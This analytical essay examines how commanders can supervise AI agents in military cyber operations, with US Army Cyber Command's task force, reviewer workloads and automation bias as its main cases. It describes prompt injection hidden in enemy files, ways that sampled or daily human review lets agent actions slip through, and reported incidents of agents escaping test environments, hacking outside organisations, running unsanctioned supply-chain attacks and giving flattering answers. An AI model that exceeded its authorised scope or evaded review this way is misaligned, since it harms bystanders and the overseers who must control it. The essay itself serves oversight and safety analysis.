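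Assessments of agents also go out of date quickly. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point wrote that agents could not yet sustain an attack with many stages. They cited a model that had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 per cent on the same test, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A commander who relied on the earlier assessment would underestimate both her own agents and the enemy's.

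### How Army Cyber Command supervises its agents

In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people who work only on AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents* (2026), the group took about 45 days to build and train agents that copied human ways of working. The command chose not to use the large companies' most capable models, partly because of their cost, so its agents may be much weaker than the ones that broke into Zero Energy.

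Each agent has a job that people also do. Some are developers or data engineers. Others are host analysts, who look for signs of intrusion on individual computers, or exploitation analysts, who study how to get into a network and use it. In AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026), Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that an agent receives a job qualification record, trains to the same standard as a person and then goes on a mission "with a human watching". When it makes a mistake, people show it the right way and it goes back for more training.

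By October the task force had planned an entire cyber protection team of agents. Such teams defend networks. Eubank said every machine team checked in daily with a human team that reviewed its work (MeriTalk, 2026). According to Ceder, a governance board within the command decides whether an agent may do a particular task unsupervised. Eubank had earlier said people were still responsible for all risk: "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf."

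Approving agents one task at a time is sensible, because an agent may be reliable at reading logs but poor at judging what a server is for. The daily check is less reassuring. Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytic support officer six months. At that rate, it would do about three months of the officer's work between daily checks. The reviewers could not repeat all of that in a day, so they would have to choose which parts to examine.

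Eubank described all this work as having a human in the loop. Strictly, that means a person must approve each action before the software takes it, so a daily check doesn't qualify. A commander who hears the phrase should find out whether someone approves each action beforehand or reviews it the next day.

The command intends to loosen its controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, Eubank said that none of the agents had strayed yet and asked, "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" Good behaviour under tight restrictions is only weak evidence of good behaviour under looser ones, so the board would need new tests at each step.

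### Defence and attack

Most of the public evidence concerns defence. Under Project Griffin, the Army plans to use agents that respond to intruders on its networks within limits set by human operators. In October, the Army was preparing to award contracts to two companies. Brian Hermann, who buys cyber tools for the Pentagon's network agency, wants to automate 75 to 80 per cent of a defender's daily work. MeriTalk reports that he expects people to at first approve the responses AI proposes, and later to let some take effect immediately. He said the Pentagon was not ready to do this on a large scale, partly because an enemy might manipulate the AI.

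Officials have said much less about attack. Eubank lists attacking networks among his agents' missions, but has not publicly described such an attack. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, Cyber Command's first chief AI officer, is responsible for bringing AI into attack and defence. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), he said that a force training a model to hack an entire country would "know going in about hospitals, schools and so on". But a staff that knows where every hospital is may still not know which ones share a server with the enemy's army. Novotny also said that the command would check that the model obeyed its instructions, and would never release a tool with no human in or on the loop.

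In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recommends requiring executive-level authorisation and a written risk assessment for high-risk American attacks that use highly autonomous agents. This would add a check, but the person giving approval would probably be even further from the technical work than a military commander.

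Agents' success in defence is limited evidence that they will be safe in an attack. A force that defends its own network can ask the administrators what a server does, watch what an agent changes and restore the data from backups. The force may be unable to do any of this in an enemy network.

An attacking agent also has to read files that the enemy controls, and the enemy can hide instructions in them. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that language models process instructions and other text as a single stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. They cite a developer's internal test in which about 1 per cent of attacks using hidden instructions succeeded. If an enemy planted 300 such instructions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of working, at least one would work about 95 per cent of the time. The US Army is studying similar methods for its own defence. In an exercise described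 in Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), participants explored how to lure and manipulate enemy agents.

### Fifty agents and fifty reviewers

Suppose a commander has 50 agents and wants a person to approve everything they do. If each agent proposes 30 actions an hour, the staff must make 1,500 decisions an hour. At two minutes per decision, the commander needs 50 reviewers working without breaks, one for each agent. To run the agents day and night in eight-hour shifts, she would need at least 150. Two minutes also gives a reviewer very little time to find out who else uses a server.

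If only 40 reviewers are available and each decision takes two minutes, they can handle 1,200 decisions an hour, and the backlog grows by 300 every hour. They could keep up by spending 96 seconds on each decision. The commander might still believe that people were checking every action, without knowing that they were checking less carefully.

She could have the staff check one action in ten, chosen at random, which would take only five reviewers. But any single harmful action would then have a 90 per cent chance of going unreviewed. If 20 actions together cause the harm, the sample has about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but the reviewer may see nothing wrong with that action on its own.

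At the rail yard, for example, one agent might copy the timetable to a new server, another might change a password, and another might shut the old server down. A reviewer could reasonably approve each action on its own. But if the signals still took their data from the old server, the agents could together cause a collision. To prevent this, someone has to review the whole plan as well as each proposed action.

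Another approach is to require approval only for risky actions. If 2 per cent of the 1,500 actions an hour are flagged as risky, five reviewers can spend ten minutes on each of those 30. This approach depends on how well the staff or their software identify risky actions. If even one in a hundred of the other 1,470 is risky, about 15 risky actions an hour will go ahead without review.

Maathuis, in *Human-Centred AI in Military Cyber Operations*, favours systems that combine a high level of automation with a high level of human control. But Dotterrer and colleagues point out that checking every action removes the advantage of speed, while checking too rarely lets errors build up. They treat the right amount of checking as an open research question.

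A commander planning an attack may not need the speed, though, because attackers can often choose when to begin, while defenders have to respond when an intruder arrives. If the operation is three weeks away, she can use fewer agents or make them wait while the staff study a complete plan.

### Agents as subordinates

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues that officers should command agents as subordinates instead of using them as tools. The author has led military cyber missions and, as a hobby, runs dozens of agents that find and buy underpriced AI hardware. The author gives them an aim and limits, and they choose how to proceed, even when they cannot reach their owner. Armed forces call this way of leading people "mission command".

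The article holds the human commander responsible for every risk because an agent cannot answer for what it does. It does not try to shift blame onto the software, which some fear would result from proposals to treat software as a subordinate in criminal law. It recommends that commanders learn what each agent can do, give it a clear purpose and build trust by observing its work.

Commanders would need to see an agent's test results on simple tasks as well as difficult ones. An officer who sees a sergeant do something very difficult can usually assume that the sergeant can do simple things too, but this assumption can fail with an agent. The article cites tests in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had managed.

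The author's experience supports the case for specialist knowledge more strongly than the article acknowledges. The author chose the model, runs it on personal machines, and says that setting suitable limits depends on understanding its behaviour. An infantry general who borrows agents from another headquarters has none of this experience. The author also has much less at stake, since a mistake might mean overpaying for a graphics card.

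Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns about agents that finish an action before anyone can step in. The commander then "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". He wants a mechanism outside the AI model to make it pause before any high-stakes action and abort if approval does not come in time. The pause helps only if the commander can understand the request before time runs out. The mechanism must also identify which actions are high-stakes, and it would not pause an attack on a server that a hospital depended on if nobody had discovered that dependency.

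The War on the Rocks article and Oktenli both hold the commander responsible, but they disagree about what an agent should do when it loses contact. The War on the Rocks article argues that it should keep acting within the commander's intent, because an enemy will try to cut communications and an agent that stops is useless in a fight. Oktenli argues that it should stop before taking any irreversible action that hasn't been approved. A commander can partly reconcile the two by letting an agent that has lost contact keep observing a network, but not delete data or shut anything down.

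### Why people trust machines too much

Human approval protects civilians only if the person sometimes refuses, and automation bias makes refusal less likely. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in a national security setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

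The survey suggests that a short course on AI could lead commanders to trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes. But it measured people's general background in AI, so it does not show the effect of teaching officers how a particular agent fails.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets were less prone to distorted judgement than the public, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers think the cadets' military education, which includes work with AI, may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it.

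The result is encouraging, but the cadets had an easier job than someone supervising a cyber-attack. They formed their own view of the aircraft before hearing the advice, whereas a general cannot look at an enemy network herself. The median cadet finished in 12 minutes, so the study does not show how well they would do near the end of a shift, after hundreds of similar decisions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's errors when this took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A reviewer in a cyber headquarters may be able to accept an agent's network map with one click, while rejecting it could mean weeks of mapping by hand. The commander can reduce the pressure to accept the map by letting reviewers send it back without producing a better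 one.

Accurate automation makes the problem worse in one respect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose an agent is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 actions and its reviewers catch 8 of those errors, so 2 get through. A better agent is wrong once in 1,000 actions, but its reviewers have grown to trust it and catch only one error in five, so an average of 0.8 errors per 1,000 actions get through. The operation is safer overall, but the reviewers contribute much less to its safety.

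People can be wrong to reject a machine's advice as well as to accept it, so teaching commanders to distrust machines would not solve the problem. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. In 2003, by contrast, the automated identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to a habit of deferring to the automated settings.

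It is safer to ask people for their own judgement before they see the machine's. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) finds that this reduces over-reliance. The AI's explanations can increase over-reliance, and they help mainly when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. Before opening the agent's report, an analyst could therefore list who probably uses a server. A commander without technical training can't make such a list, but before the briefing she can write down what would make her refuse the attack.

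### Displays for commanders who are not specialists

The Pentagon tried to make cyber operations easier to direct long before it had AI agents. In 2012 its research agency, DARPA, announced Plan X, a programme to let forces plan, carry out and assess cyber operations much as they would other military operations. Its developers built visual displays of networks that let users put together an operation without writing code. A successor, Project IKE, passed to Cyber Command in 2021.

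Army Cyber Command's AI tool GuardianGPT lets soldiers question data in plain English, and a related tool, NimbusAI, helps find threats in the data. *Speed as a Weapon*, an Army news story (Garrett, 2026), says the tools turn raw network data into briefings for commanders. According to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*, another tool, GHOSTCREW, predicts attack paths and recommends actions to red teams, giving junior operators the benefit of veterans' insight.

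These tools help a commander use information the force already has. They can also make a network look better understood than it is. A map of the data centre might show the army's and the hospital's servers with no line between them. The gap could mean that an analyst has checked and found no connection, or that nobody has looked. A good display would show which is true, when someone last checked each part, and the evidence.

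A clear answer in plain English can mislead in the same way. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work in which people who received fluent help from AI felt they understood a great deal but learned the least. Well-rehearsed human briefers have long posed a similar risk to commanders, but a general can ask an AI tool follow-up questions for an hour and come away feeling that she has investigated the matter herself, even if every answer drew on the same outdated map.

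### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In several incidents reported in 2026, agents exceeded the limits that people had set for them. AISI reported that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cyber test involving seven models and 122 runs. AI companies also disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. None of these incidents was a military operation, but they happened at organisations with far more technical knowledge of AI than most headquarters have.

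Evidence about a single model can also be mixed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Such attacks reach victims by tampering with software they depend on. Both findings could be right, since a model may stay within its limits in one kind of task and exceed them in another. Commanders therefore need results from tests that resemble the planned attack.

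The incidents may also affect what the law expects of commanders. A government institute has now published a case of an agent attacking a system outside its assigned target, so it will be harder than it was before 2026 for a commander to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. A reasonable commander would at least ask what prevents the agent in her operation from doing the same.

### Whether experts can still check the work

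GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Much of that was probably the same material processed again at each step. But even 1 per cent of the total is about 550,000 words. An expert reading 250 words a minute would need more than 36 hours to read that much, while the run took about 15 hours. The expert would also have to understand techniques the model devised during the run.

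Experts can check many of an agent's results without reading how it reached them. For example, they can test a new tool on a copy of the target or try a recovered password. A claim that nothing else depends on a server is much harder to check, because the experts would have to repeat much of the agent's search to confirm that it missed no connection.

They could give that job to a second agent and compare the two lists of connections. As with human analysts, the second opinion is most useful if it is independent, so the agents should use different models and start from the raw data. An agent that checks another tool's work may also defer to it. *Trusting the Tool* investigates this risk in AI models that examine software for weaknesses.

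Agents are in one way easier to assess than human advisers, because a force can test an agent on hundreds of networks and count the connections it misses, which it can rarely do with an analyst. A general could use the results without understanding how the agent works. However, the results would apply only to the version the force tested, and Army Cyber Command retrains its agents when they make mistakes.

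An agent may give the answer its user seems to want, as the operator Neil did when he told his superiors that his attack would work, whatever he really thought. AISI has found that the wording of a question affects how much a model does this. A general who asks "This won't affect the hospital, will it?" may get a more reassuring answer than one who asks "Who would lose service?" Her staff can ask the agent both questions and see whether the answer changes, a check that would be unlikely to work with Neil.

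Over time, using agents could make it harder to train new experts. Hermann wants agents to do routine work so that people can concentrate on harder problems, and he expects to need at least as many people as before. But today's veterans learned to recognise suspicious results partly by doing routine work. If agents take over all of it, in ten years a force could have plenty of reviewers but few who can tell when an agent is wrong. Trainees could map part of each target by hand before seeing the agent's version, which would also give the staff an independent check on the agent's work.

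### What a commander should ask about agents

Agents narrow the gap between commanders with specialist knowledge and those without it. An agent could read a test report for a general with no technical training and point out that the tool being tested uses up memory on shared machines, a defect she would once have needed a specialist to find. But she could not tell whether the agent had missed a worse one. Specialist knowledge therefore matters most in the people who design tests for the agents and examine the agents' failures, including the officer who leads the unit.

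Expert teams also need to change how they divide responsibility. An analyst who vouches for a map can explain it under questioning and may lose a promotion if the work is careless. An agent faces no such professional consequences, so a named person must vouch for each piece of its work. That person needs enough time to check the work, because approval without a proper check provides very little assurance.

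Limits set before launch matter more when agents act faster than people can review their actions. They also become harder to design, because agents that are good at getting through an enemy's defences may find ways around their own restrictions.

Before the attack on the data centre, the commander could ask her staff the following questions. The answers are invented.

| Question | An answer that should worry her | An answer she can use |
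| --- | --- | --- |
| What has the agent shown it can do? | "It passed the analysts' course." | "It found 188 of 200 known connections on our test networks. We haven't tested it on hospital systems." |
| What does a person approve? | "There's a human in the loop." | "The agent maps the network alone. Captain Lee approves every deletion." |
| How much can it do before anyone looks? | "We check its work every day." | "It stops after 20 changes and waits for us." |
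| What has changed since you tested it? | "Only a routine update." | "We retrained it on Tuesday and are repeating the tests. We'll have the results tomorrow." |
| What does it do if it loses contact? | "It continues the mission." | "It can go on reading files, but it can't change anything." |

A commander can use these answers without knowing how a language model works, but she does need to know that retraining can change an agent's behaviour, that an agent that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at an easy one, and that "in the loop" can describe very different amounts of supervision. Officers could learn this in training, and Army Cyber Command has planned an event to teach its workforce what AI can and cannot do.

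The command could also test its supervision by having instructors put errors into agents' reports, some obvious and some plausible, and count how many the reviewers and the commander caught during a normal shift. If the reviewers caught only 3 of 20, the commander would know not to rely on them in a real attack, and could slow the agents down or give the reviewers fewer decisions.
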